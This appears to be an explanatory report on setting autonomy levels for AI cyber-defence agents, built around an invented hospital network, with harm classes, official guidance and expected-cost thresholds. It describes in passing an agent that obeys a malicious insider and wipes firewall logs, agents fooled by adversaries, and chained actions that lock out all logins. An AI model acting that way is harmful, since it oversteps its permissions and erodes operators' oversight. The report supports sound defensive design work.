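# How much autonomy to give AI agents in cyber defence: liability, accountability and safety cases

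## What automated cyber defence does, and what has to be decided

Automated cyber defence uses software to stop or contain attacks on computer systems, or to repair the damage, without a person carrying out every step. In its simpler forms, a firewall drops traffic from an address on a blocklist, or an antivirus program isolates a suspicious file. The newer form is the defence agent, an AI system that chooses defensive actions and carries them out. A defensive action is a single step, such as blocking an internet address, disconnecting a computer from the network, disabling a user's account or installing a software patch.

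Each of those steps can also hurt the organisation it protects. The blocked address may belong to a supplier, and the disabled account may belong to a surgeon. The deployer (the organisation that uses an agent on systems it is responsible for) therefore has to decide before any attack which steps the agent may take alone and which must wait for a person.

Security operations centres, teams that watch for signs of intrusion and respond to them, currently do most of this work. *PocketAgents* (2026), a paper on a library of small defence agents, describes the strain on these teams from high volumes of alerts, written response procedures that analysts adapt as they go, and some attackers who move faster than anyone can sort the alerts by hand.

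### One attack on a hospital network

An invented network of three hospitals has 8,000 computers and two analysts on night duty. All figures and times in this example, here and later, are illustrative. At 02:10 an admissions clerk opens an attachment that looks like a referral letter. The document starts a hidden program, which contacts an unfamiliar internet address, and monitoring software on the clerk's computer raises an alert. The alert joins a queue. An analyst reaches it at 02:31, finds that no other computer on the network has ever contacted that address, and starts searching the login records. At 02:40 she sees that the clerk's account has just logged in to the pharmacy server, which clerks have no reason to use.

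Responders divide the work after an intrusion into analysis, containment, eradication and recovery. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses the same four stages. Until 02:40 the analyst has only done analysis. Containment starts when she blocks the address at the firewall, disables the clerk's account and isolates the clerk's computer, all by 02:48. The pharmacy server is harder to isolate because wards use it to dispense drugs and she has no authority to disconnect it. She rings the on-call manager, who rings the chief pharmacist, and at 03:10 they agree to cut it off. Eradication (removing the hidden program, changing the stolen passwords) and recovery (restoring the server from a clean copy) take two more days.

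An agent could do nearly all of this. It could read the alert as it arrives, run the same searches and, if the hospital gave it the controls, block, disable and disconnect. A mistake in reading or reporting would waste some of the analyst's time, but a mistake in using the controls could affect the wards.

The clerk's account might have turned up on the pharmacy server because a supplier's overnight maintenance job was borrowing it, which is sloppy but harmless. At 02:40 the login records would look the same as in an attack. If the hospital disconnected the server at once, the wards could lose their drug orders for nothing. That would be a wrongful action, meaning a defensive action taken against something harmless, or one that does more damage than the attack would have done. But if the intruder is real, waiting until 03:10 gives them another half hour to spread to whatever else the server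 can reach. Rik Ferguson, an executive at the security company Forescout, says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in medical and other critical systems, "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". This is a vendor's opinion, given without measurements, but the pharmacy example shows how it could be true.

### Rules, scripts and agents

Much of what vendors sell as autonomous is only automated. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, borrows the distinction from robotics. An automated system executes predefined tasks, however complicated, while an autonomous one perceives its surroundings, reasons about uncertainty and adapts to situations its designers did not program it to handle. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy by independent decision-making in unpredictable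 environments.

A scripted playbook might tell the hospital's system to isolate an office computer and open a ticket if the antivirus program finds a known virus on it. Anyone can read the script beforehand and list everything it will do. But it would have done nothing at 02:40, because nobody had written a rule about clerks' accounts on the pharmacy server. An agent might well have caught the odd login, but the hospital can list in advance only the actions the agent could take, not when it will take each one.

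Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *BlueSTAR*, which keeps a fixed, fast response for known threats and passes only the cases that need context to language models. They give three reasons: raw logs arrive faster than current models can process them, single events are often ambiguous, and unconstrained model actions can bring significant operational risk. They tested the system on two practice networks, called cyber ranges, against seven attack chains modelled on real intrusions, and report successful defence against stolen credentials, repeated break-ins and several attackers at once. The result is encouraging, but taking a server offline on a range doesn't disrupt a real service such as patient care.

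Mayoral-Vilches warns that calling an automated tool autonomous can lead the organisations that buy it to cut human oversight just when the tool meets something outside its programming. His main example is XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches has an interest in the argument because he builds a competing tool, but XBOW's makers have themselves disclosed the review.

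### Five levels of permission

The autonomy levels below measure only whether a person must approve a system's actions, which is separate from how well the system chooses them. A simple firewall rule acts without anyone's approval, while a very capable agent can be limited to giving advice. The scale was made for this report, and no law or standard uses it.

| Autonomy level | What the agent may do | The pharmacy server at 02:40 |
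|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the action is forbidden to it | The agent has no means of disconnecting the server |
| 1 | Advise | It recommends disconnection and gives its reasons; the analyst does the rest |
| 2 | Act after approval | It prepares the disconnection and waits; if nobody answers, the server stays on |
| 3 | Act unless a person vetoes within a set time | It gives five minutes' notice; if nobody answers, the server goes off |
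| 4 | Act and report | It disconnects the server at once and sends the analyst a record |

Levels 2 and 3 differ in what happens when no analyst responds, which may be often with two analysts on duty and a full queue. Levels apply to classes of action, not to the agent as a whole, so the same agent might hold level 4 for blocking an outside address and level 1 for anything that touches the pharmacy. The autonomy ceiling for a class of action is the highest level that the deployer allows for it under stated conditions.

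Published scales don't measure the same thing as the table, so a buyer should ask which scale a vendor is using. Mayoral-Vilches grades tools from 0 to 5 by how much of the job they can do, from planning and scanning for flaws to exploiting and mitigating them. He does not consider a system fully autonomous if a person can veto its actions at any point, so only level 4 in the table could meet his test. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) is closer to the table. It adapts the levels of driving automation into five levels for security operations, from 0, where analysts handle every alert by hand, to 4. It also relates the degree of autonomy to the task's complexity, its risk and the trust the system has earned, each scored between 0 and 1.

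The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public body that advises on defence against cyber attack, uses broader categories. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the NCSC's guidance on AI agents distinguishes between systems whose actions people approve beforehand, systems that people monitor and can interrupt, and systems that run without human review. The first two correspond roughly to levels 2 and 3. Level 4 fits the third less well, because the agent must still report and a person should read its reports.

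### From a NATO workshop to Cyber Shield

The idea of a defence agent took shape in military research. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) reported the findings of a workshop that the NATO research group IST-152 held in Prague in October 2017. They expected future defence to rely on partially autonomous agents that patrol their own side's network and react far faster than people can, before hostile software does major damage or destroys the agents. Some agents would run in vehicles or missiles with unreliable connections and no analyst on call.

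The group also asked how to keep an agent from making destructive mistakes. For weapon systems, it suggested either leaving the final decision to a human or placing the lethal functions on a physically separate tier that even a rogue agent could not reach. The second option is level 0 in its strict form. An agent told not to disconnect the pharmacy server can still do so if it has the credentials. DIGIT reports similar advice from the NCSC, that deployers should add technical controls and not rely on prompts alone.

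By 2023 the field consisted mostly of simulators and competitions. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute in London and CSET at Georgetown University in Washington, is based on a literature review and interviews with 23 experts. It concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. One leading competition of the time simulated thirteen computers and offered 158 possible defensive actions, of which the winning entry considered 36. Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous system in operational use and placed the goal of autonomous cyber defence "years into the future".

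That forecast is now out of date, but their description of the policy problem has held up better. An agent that must wait for approval at every step loses its speed. But some actions, such as stopping a service or wiping a computer, are so risky that even human defenders rarely have full authority to take them alone, as in the example of the analyst and the pharmacy server. Lohn and colleagues called for matching the level of autonomy to the risk of each decision, and asked whether some actions should always need a human's authorisation.

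Since then much of the research has turned to large language models, which can interpret fragmentary evidence and write commands for a particular system. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes agents in modern security operations centres that watch traffic, detect anomalies and start containment with little delay. A literature survey is weak evidence of how many organisations allow this, or for which actions. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response*, published seven months later, still describes current practice as relying heavily on human operators. On a test network of 33 components under three attack scenarios, its system's recovery rate was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than those of leading language models. Agents that contain attacks are in use, but the strongest published results come from test networks.

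Governments have begun to plan on a larger scale. In April 2026 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a "national cyber shield", as Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* records, and on 7 July the NCSC published the plan for what it now calls Cyber Shield. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses while "blue" agents defend them. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists six capabilities that the programme needs:

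- reliable and explainable AI for cybersecurity
- federated agents, which work across organisations
- discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities
- coordinated detection and response
- national-level scanning
- national-level mitigation

Much of this does not exist yet. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning of British networks exists in some form but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not, and that the NCSC gave no timeline. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) had earlier reported a hope of having the system running within five years. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio told SecurityWeek that old equipment and slow patching will keep most organisations from defending at machine speed. The NCSC advises deployers to automate the lowest-risk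 actions first.

ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the NCSC wants system owners to control the agents and be able to authorise them to make significant changes in real time. A national programme may supply the agent, but the hospital would still have to decide what the agent may do to the pharmacy server.

### What limits the permission

Liability is the duty to pay for harm. If the agent disconnects the pharmacy server over a maintenance job and delays a patient's treatment, the patient may seek compensation from the hospital, and the hospital may seek it from the agent's developer or the company that runs its security centre. Lohn and colleagues write that an agent can miss a new or known kind of attack, overreact to an imagined threat, or fall for a trick that would fool no human, and that in any of these cases it may be unclear who is at fault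 and how to assess the damage. They add that security vendors and hired penetration testers already face similar uncertainty, and in 2023 they saw no need for immediate regulation. An agent that waits and lets an attack spread can also cause a loss, so a low autonomy level does not rule out claims.

Accountability concerns who must answer for an action and who has the power to intervene in it. The person accountable for an action may not be the one liable for it. An insurer may pay for the lost night in the pharmacy without being able to explain any of the decisions behind it, while the analyst who can explain them all owes nothing. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends naming the individuals or groups responsible for what an agent does. Naming them is of little use unless they can also act. The experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted agents to record each decision and its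 rationale, and operators to have a clear view of events and a way to redirect or shut down the system. At level 3, the analyst can veto an action only if she sees the notice before the five minutes run out.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The hospital might claim that the agent can disable a clerk's account at night without approval, and support the claim with a record of what the agent would have done over several months, the time it takes to restore an account, and the results of deliberate attempts to fool the agent. In 2018, Kott and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of machine learning would let engineers formally prove what an agent can and cannot do. They also suggested gaining confidence through exhaustive testing or by having several agents vote on each step. Eight years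 later, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* still reports no formal safety guarantees for autonomous incident response when conditions change or an adversary manipulates the agent. The hospital's argument will therefore rest on tests and records that are specific to each action, so months of correctly disabling clerks' accounts would give almost no support to a claim about the pharmacy server.

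## Sort defensive actions by the harm a wrong one can do

Before the hospital sets any autonomy levels, it has to group the agent's actions by the harm each would do if it were wrong. That harm is separate from how often the agent is wrong. The error rate can change with every new model and every attacker who learns to fool the agent, but the wards need the pharmacy server just as much whichever model is running.

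Someone has to do this well before an attack. At 02:40 nobody has time to find out which wards depend on which server.

### Five questions about each action

Reversibility means whether, and how fast, the hospital can undo both an action and the harm it did in the meantime. An administrator can delete a firewall rule in seconds. A revoked login certificate generally stays revoked, so the hospital has to issue a new one and check the identity of whoever collects it. Some patches uninstall cleanly, while others convert a database to a format that the older version cannot read. The hospital should also check that an action doesn't remove the means of undoing it. If an agent disables the administrators' own accounts, or changes a firewall rule and so cuts off remote access to the firewall, someone has to drive to the data centre to make a repair that would otherwise take a minute.

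Blast radius is the number of systems, people and organisations that one action can affect. To estimate it, the hospital has to count everything that depends on the target. For example, the emergency departments of all three hospitals may view their scans through one imaging server. Some accounts are used by software, so disabling one that looks dormant might stop the program that carries blood results from the laboratory to the wards.

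It also matters whose system the action touches. The hospital can find out what its own computers do, but it knows much less about a scanner that a supplier maintains or a cloud service it shares with other customers. The supplier also cannot quickly fix a change that nobody told it about. The server an attacker is using is the extreme case, because it may belong to an innocent company that the same intruder broke into, and probing it may be a crime whatever the motive.

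Whether anyone could be physically hurt works better as a pass/fail test than as one score among several. If the hospital gave each answer points and added them up, a drug infusion pump might seem fairly safe to disconnect, since it is a single device, the hospital owns it, and a technician can reconnect it in a minute. Those points could outweigh the danger to the patient attached to it.

Finally, an action can destroy evidence. Switching off a computer wipes its working memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program, and reinstalling its software wipes the disk. Disconnecting the computer from the network but leaving it running preserves both. Investigators need this evidence to find out how the intruder got in, and the hospital needs it to check whether its agent was right.

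*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in the other Five Eyes countries, describes a hypothetical case. A company lets an update agent write to the whole file system so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, even though the insider has no special IT rights.

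### Eight actions at the hospital

For the invented hospital network, the answers might look like this. They are illustrative, and another hospital could reach different ones.

| Action | Undoing it | Blast radius | Whose system | Physical harm | Evidence | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known malicious domain | Seconds | Small, unless the domain also hosts something staff need | Hospital's | Unlikely | Kept | Low |
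| Isolate one laptop | Minutes | One user | Hospital's | Unlikely in an office, possible on a ward | Kept if it stays on | Low in an office |
| Disable one account | Minutes | One person, or any software that uses the account | Hospital's | Depends on the holder | Kept | Low for a clerk, high for a surgeon on duty |
| Isolate an imaging server | Minutes to reconnect, hours to clear the backlog | Three hospitals | Hospital's, with supplier support | Yes, through delayed diagnosis | Kept if it stays on | High |
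| Revoke all credentials | Days | All staff and much of the software | Hospital's, but suppliers log in too | Yes | Kept, though investigators may lose access to it | High |
| Install an emergency patch | From minutes to never | Every computer that receives it | Hospital's, running a supplier's code | Depends on the computer | May overwrite traces | High until tested |
| Change a medical device's network access | Minutes, but a missed alarm stays missed | One device, or every device of that model | Hospital's, within the manufacturer's conditions | Yes | Usually kept | High |
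| Probe the attacker's server | Impossible | Unknown | Someone else's | Unknown | May alert the attacker, who can delete it | High |

Several rows have no single answer. "Disable one account" is too broad to be a class, because the harm depends on whose account it is and when the agent disables it. A usable class specifies the action, the targets and the conditions, for example disabling an admissions clerk's account at night, one account at a time. Such targets and conditions later become part of the agent's operating envelope, which sets out the assets, times, data and actions for which it is authorised.

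An action's class can also depend on which organisation takes it. ITPro reports that the NCSC's plans for Cyber Shield include automated blocking of known malicious domains and networks at national scale. If the hospital blocks a harmless domain, its own staff notice and complain. A national block could cut off every organisation that uses the domain, and most of them would be unable to lift it themselves.

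This sorting doesn't work if the hospital's equipment list is wrong. A laptop may be listed as office equipment although a radiologist has been using it to read scans for a year. Ferguson, the Forescout executive, also told Professional Security that AI "cannot compensate for poor asset visibility". A cautious hospital would put any computer whose purpose is unknown in the high-harm class. That might leave the agent with little to do in its first months, but it gives the hospital a good reason to finish the list.

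The hospital can often move an action to a lower harm category by limiting its scope. It could send the emergency patch to ten office computers and wait an hour before sending it anywhere else. It could block the imaging server's internet access but keep its connections to scanners and wards. This would hamper an intruder who controls the server from outside, but not one who is already moving between the hospital's own machines.

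Some useful defences do little direct harm when they go wrong. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes the NCSC's November 2026 advice on attacks by automated tools. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and using honeytokens, which are decoys placed where no legitimate user would go. A rate limit set too low slows people down but doesn't lock them out. A badly placed honeytoken causes a false alarm, which doesn't harm the wards unless an agent is allowed to act on it.

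### The NCSC's five criteria

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, proposed a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is. It appeared in the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically*, whose main argument is that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can.

Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the break-in works or the planted program connects back to the attacker. Defensive work often has no such signal. It also takes place on the live systems it is meant to protect, so a patch can take down the VPN (the encrypted connection that staff use from outside) and a firewall rule can disrupt part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that,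 to some board members, a botched defence that brings down the company's IT would look much like a successful attack.

Martin gives the framework's criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, uses different terms in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*: potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. The two lists seem to match, with scope corresponding to reach, potency to impact, recoverability to reversibility, and rollout confidence to predictability. Rollout confidence presumably means how sure the defender is that a change will go as planned. Neither account includes a formula for combining the criteria.

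Reach and reversibility correspond to blast radius and reversibility in the hospital's table, and criticality would cover much of the physical danger. Predictability is a useful addition, meaning how well the hospital knows beforehand what an action will do. This is different from whether the agent has correctly recognised an attack. The agent might be right that a server needs an urgent patch, but the patch might still stop the server from starting. Neither list names ownership or evidence, so a hospital that adopts the NCSC's criteria should add them.

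Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports about current threats for human analysts. Technology consultant Heaton (2026), interpreting the post in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, describes safe starting tasks as those in which the tool advises a person, the set of systems is limited, and mistakes are easy to undo.

An agent limited to giving advice could still save a good deal of time. In the hospital's attack, the first alert waited 21 minutes in a queue. An agent that only read logs and rang the analyst could have removed most of that delay, though not the later half hour spent finding someone authorised to disconnect the server.

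Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, suggests approving whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Each class would need a clear owner for the systems involved, a fixed check that the action is valid, and a tested way to reverse it. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need a person's approval. This is a vendor's opinion that no trial has tested, but it follows from sorting actions by harm. The chief pharmacist could approve some actions in advance, so the on-call manager wouldn't have to call her about them at three in the morning.

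### How to prove that a low-risk action is low risk

Actions are at the safe end of the table because somebody judged them harmless. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon wants research into how to prove deterministically, meaning with certainty rather than high probability, that a "low risk" action really is low risk. He suggests that AI might analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect to it, or take apart a system's software to show exactly which network calls it could make.

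Logs can make an action look harmless even when it would block a rare but legitimate use. Suppose the hospital wants its agent to close an old remote-access route whenever the route looks suspicious. Ninety days of logs show no legitimate use, but an engineer connects that way once a year to calibrate a radiotherapy machine. Keeping logs for longer makes it less likely that they will miss such a use, but doesn't rule it out.

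Analysing a program's code is more promising than relying on its past behaviour, because it also covers what the program could do. No method can work this out exactly for every program, but an analysis can err on the safe side by listing every address the program might contact, including some that it never will. If a domain is missing from that list, blocking it cannot break the program. But if the program reads its addresses from a settings file or receives them from another server, the list may have to include the whole internet, and then it can't show that any domain is safe to block.

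A complete proof about software would also not cover what people do. A doctor might look up antidotes on a website that no hospital program contacts, and the agent could block that site without breaking any program. Martin reports that Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and that the NCSC plans a research agenda on it called "AI for Cyber Defence". Until that research produces something usable, the hospital should treat "low harm" as a judgement to test and revise.

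### Two sets of joint guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers AI agents in general. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest looking for a lower-risk solution first, such as abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it.

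In the hospital's table, blocking a malicious domain fits within that advice, and isolating an office laptop probably does. Disabling a clerk's account is harder to place because one mistake does little harm, but the agent needs rights on the login system, which is as critical as anything the hospital runs. The agencies write that an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce, so the hospital would have to limit the agent's permission to clerks' accounts. If the login system cannot enforce that limit, the task is not low-risk, however carefully someone words the agent's instructions.

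NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (12 August 2026) is more encouraging. Agencies from Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia wrote it, and no American agency is listed as an author. It explains how organisations can use AI in six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. New Zealand's NCSC introduces it by saying that human oversight, governance and secure design remain essential, and that ordinary security fundamentals matter most.

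A vendor would be stretching the word "respond" if it quoted it as official support for an agent that disconnects servers. AI can help with a response by sorting alerts or drafting a containment plan, without the power to disconnect anything. The four agencies behind the August guidance also put their names to the stricter document, so they probably did not mean to contradict it. The two are compatible if AI may assist in all six functions but agents may act alone only on low-risk tasks. On that reading, an agent could advise the analyst about the imaging server but could not isolate it by itself.

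### Undone on the screen but not on the ward

It is an easy mistake to sort actions by how long the command takes to reverse, because that leaves out the time before anyone notices the error. Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the imaging server at 02:41. The radiographer assumes a routine fault and tries twice more before she rings the IT desk. The analyst realises what happened at 03:05, and the server is back by 03:07. The log records a two-minute reversal, but the server was unavailable for 26 minutes.

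On the wards, doctors could not see new scans for 26 minutes. One of the patients waiting may have had a stroke, and stroke treatment depends on a scan and becomes less effective with delay. The scanners kept working but stored their images under temporary numbers, so staff had to match images to patients by hand until 05:30, with some risk of a mix-up. The effects lasted nearly three hours, and they may be permanent for the patient with the suspected stroke.

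The time entered under "undoing it" should therefore run from the action until the service is normal again. Most of that time may pass before anyone notices a problem, and reversing the action faster does not shorten that delay. The hospital can measure the whole interval in a rehearsal if clinical staff take part, whereas an IT team rehearsing alone would have recorded two minutes.

### Harmless steps that add up

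Sorting actions one at a time also overlooks their combined effects. The hospital network has two login servers, and either can serve all three hospitals. While one is running, restarting the other to install a tested patch is harmless, and isolating it is tolerable. At 02:50 the agent patches the first server, which takes twenty minutes to restart. At 02:55 it sees a suspicious connection to the second and isolates it. Each action is in a permitted class, but together they prevent everyone in the three hospitals from logging in.

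ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may chain tools or actions in unexpected sequences, turning minor errors into major problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's view that problems are harder to spot when actions happen faster than people can review them.

Low-harm actions can also add up when an agent repeats them. Isolating one laptop affects one user, but if a faulty detection rule flags a legitimate software update, the agent might isolate thirty laptops on one floor. An attacker could cause this on purpose by making failed login attempts on fifty nurses' accounts so that the agent disables them all.

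The hospital cannot list every bad combination beforehand. With 8,000 computers, there are about 32 million ways to isolate just two. Splitting the work among specialised agents limits what each can do. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Oesch and colleagues favour this design, in which each agent handles only one stage of defence or a narrow part of one. But one agent could still patch the first login server while another isolated the second, although neither action would be unusual on its own.

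A limit on the resulting state of the network works better than a list of forbidden sequences. The hospital could require that one login server has answered a test login within the past minute before any agent acts on the other. It could also cap isolations at three per ward per hour, counted across all its agents. The system has to check these conditions before every action. The Five Eyes agencies describe a weakness in how permissions are checked, where software checks an agent's rights only at start-up and keeps relying on the result after circumstances have changed.

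If fast-spreading malware is on fifty laptops, an agent capped at three isolations would leave the other 47 connected. So when the agent reaches the cap, it should keep preparing isolations but ask a person to approve them, which is a drop from level 4 to level 2.

Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC's interim advice includes being able to halt an agent immediately. Halting prevents the agent's next step, but the login servers stay down until someone restores them. To do that, the analyst needs an ordered list of what the agent did, stored where she can read it without logging in.

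## Decide when acting at once beats waiting for approval

Once the hospital knows how much harm a wrong action would do, it can compare that with the harm from waiting, such as the half-hour delay while the analyst got permission to disconnect the pharmacy server.

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, writes that users must balance the risk of an agent harming a friendly computer against the losses if the agent does nothing, and admits that this answer isn't fully comforting. Putting numbers on the risk and the losses makes the answer more useful.

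### The threshold

Let p be the chance that the alert is real, D the extra loss if a real attack runs while a person decides, and C the loss from a wrongful action. We assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake.

If the agent acts at once, the hospital loses C whenever the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the agent waits, the reviewer stops every wrongful action, and the hospital loses D only when the attack is real. The expected cost of waiting is pD. Acting at once is therefore cheaper when

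pD > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + D).

D includes only the damage that the delay causes, and it is easy to overestimate D by entering the whole damage of an attack. Suppose ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment) would cost the three hospitals $10 million, and half an hour's delay raises the chance of that by six percentage points. Then D is $600,000. These figures, like the others for the hospital below, are illustrative.

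For an office laptop, C might be $500 for a clerk's lost morning and a technician's time, and D might be $50,000. The threshold is 500/50,500, or about 1%. For the imaging server, with C at $400,000 and D at $600,000, the threshold is 40%.

A 1% threshold means that isolating laptops can be worthwhile even if 99 isolations in 100 are mistakes. Few managers would guess that. But staff who repeatedly lose their laptops for no reason will start using their own, which adds a cost that the $500 figure leaves out.

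Errors in estimating D matter more for the server than for the laptop. If the true D is half or double the estimate, the laptop's threshold moves to 2% or 0.5%, which rarely changes the decision. The server's threshold moves to 57% or 25%, so an alert with a 30% chance of being real could fall on either side of it. The hospital's choice would then depend on the value of D, which nobody knows well.

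### A reviewer who misses things

Real reviewers approve some wrongful actions, for reasons that include fatigue and too much trust in the machine. Let r be the fraction of false alarms that the reviewer catches. Waiting now saves only (1 − p)rC, and the agent should act at once when

pD > (1 − p)rC.

For the imaging server at p = 0.3, the expected cost of the delay is 0.3 × $600,000, or $180,000. A perfect reviewer saves 0.7 × $400,000, or $280,000, so the agent should wait. If the reviewer catches only half the false alarms, waiting saves $140,000, so the agent should act at once. For the same server and attack, waiting is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.64.

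Reviewers also sometimes reject actions that are needed. If the analyst refuses to isolate a server that is under attack, the hospital loses much more than D, which weakens the case for waiting.

Kott thinks people will seldom make better decisions than the agent during an attack. He compares them to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears. He thinks the defender's chances are worse, because roads suit human drivers but network events are too many and too fast for any human. He would have people shape the agent beforehand through its goals, training data and tests, and adjust its constraints afterwards. He argues by analogy and gives no measurements. He also has in mind a vehicle or robot with no human defender on board, where malware may have cut or faked communications. The hospital's analyst can phone the supplier and learn that the maintenance job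 is genuine, which the agent could not tell from the login records.

The hospital also shouldn't use the formula to justify handing the server over to the agent just because its own reviews are poor. In the example above, raising r from 0.5 to 1 would save $140,000 per alert, which would pay for a good deal of training and a better list of people to call.

Waiting half an hour and acting at once are not the only choices either, since autonomy level 3 leaves time for a veto. Assume that five minutes' notice costs a sixth as much delay as half an hour, $100,000 instead of $600,000, and that the analyst sees the notice half the time. At level 2, assume that someone always answers within the half hour. The expected costs at p = 0.3 are then:

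| What the agent does | Reviewer catches every false alarm | Reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Waits half an hour for approval (level 2) | $180,000 | $320,000 |
| Acts after five minutes unless vetoed (level 3) | $170,000 | $240,000 |
| Acts at once (level 4) | $280,000 | $280,000 |

Level 3 costs least in both columns, but with the perfect reviewer the difference is only $10,000, and it disappears if the analyst sees slightly fewer notices. A milder action can cost less than all three. Suppose the agent immediately cuts the server's internet connection, which costs $20,000 if the alert is false and halves the damage an intruder can do while the analyst decides about the rest. With a perfect reviewer, the expected cost falls to $104,000.

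### Most alerts are false

All of this depends on p, which people tend to overestimate because they assume that a detector that is right 99.9% of the time about harmless events will raise almost no false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows why that is wrong, using a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations that logs a million events a day. Two intrusions leave ten traces each, so 20 of the million events are malicious.

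At that site, a detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Only 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every malicious event. Axelsson calculated that for two thirds of alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, even with perfect detection. He says his inputs were assumptions, and modern logs look different, but the same problem arises wherever harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

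At p = 2%, the hospital should isolate the laptop, whose threshold is 1%, and leave the imaging server alone. But isolating the laptop may be the wrong choice, depending on what the hospital counts when it calculates p. The 20 malicious events belong to two intrusions. If the 1,000 false alarms fall on 1,000 different laptops, the agent wrongly isolates 1,000 laptops, at a total cost of $500,000, to avoid two losses of $50,000 each. Counted per laptop, p is only 0.2%, which is below the threshold. A vendor's precision figure may count events, alerts or whole incidents, but the formula requires a count of the decisions that the agent would actually take.

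More evidence can raise p quickly. At 2%, the odds of a real attack are about one to 50. If the agent then finds a second clue that is 50 times as common in attacks as in innocent use, the odds become roughly even, which is above the server's 40% threshold. The second clue has to be independent of the first, so two detectors that read the same login record count as one clue. A clue that is equally common in attacks and innocent use doesn't change p. The login on the pharmacy server would be such a clue if maintenance jobs used clerks' accounts as often as intruders do.

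This suggests waiting briefly to gather evidence, which can help even when no person is available. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for this problem, in which the defender neither acts on every signal nor ignores them all. Acting on every signal is wasteful when intruders are rare, and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. How long the agent can wait depends on how fast the attacker moves.

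### How fast attackers move

The public figures come from companies that sell detection or response. Each company measured its own cases, and several timed different things. For criminal intrusions, CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time, which it defines as the time between first access and movement to another system. A competitor, ReliaQuest, measured the same interval in its customers' incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). Sophos (2026) analysed 661 cases from 70 countries, handled between November 2024 and October 2025, and timed how long intruders took to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls logins in many organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives figures from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which include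 the time until the gang that broke in hands its access to another gang.

| Interval | Figure | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| First access to a second system | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First access to a second system | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes | ReliaQuest, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| First access to hand-over | Median 22 seconds | Mandiant, in Kutscher |
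| First access to Active Directory | Median 3.4 hours | Sophos |
| Start of the attack to its discovery | Median 3 days | Sophos |
| Start of the attack to its discovery | Median 14 days | Mandiant, in Kutscher |

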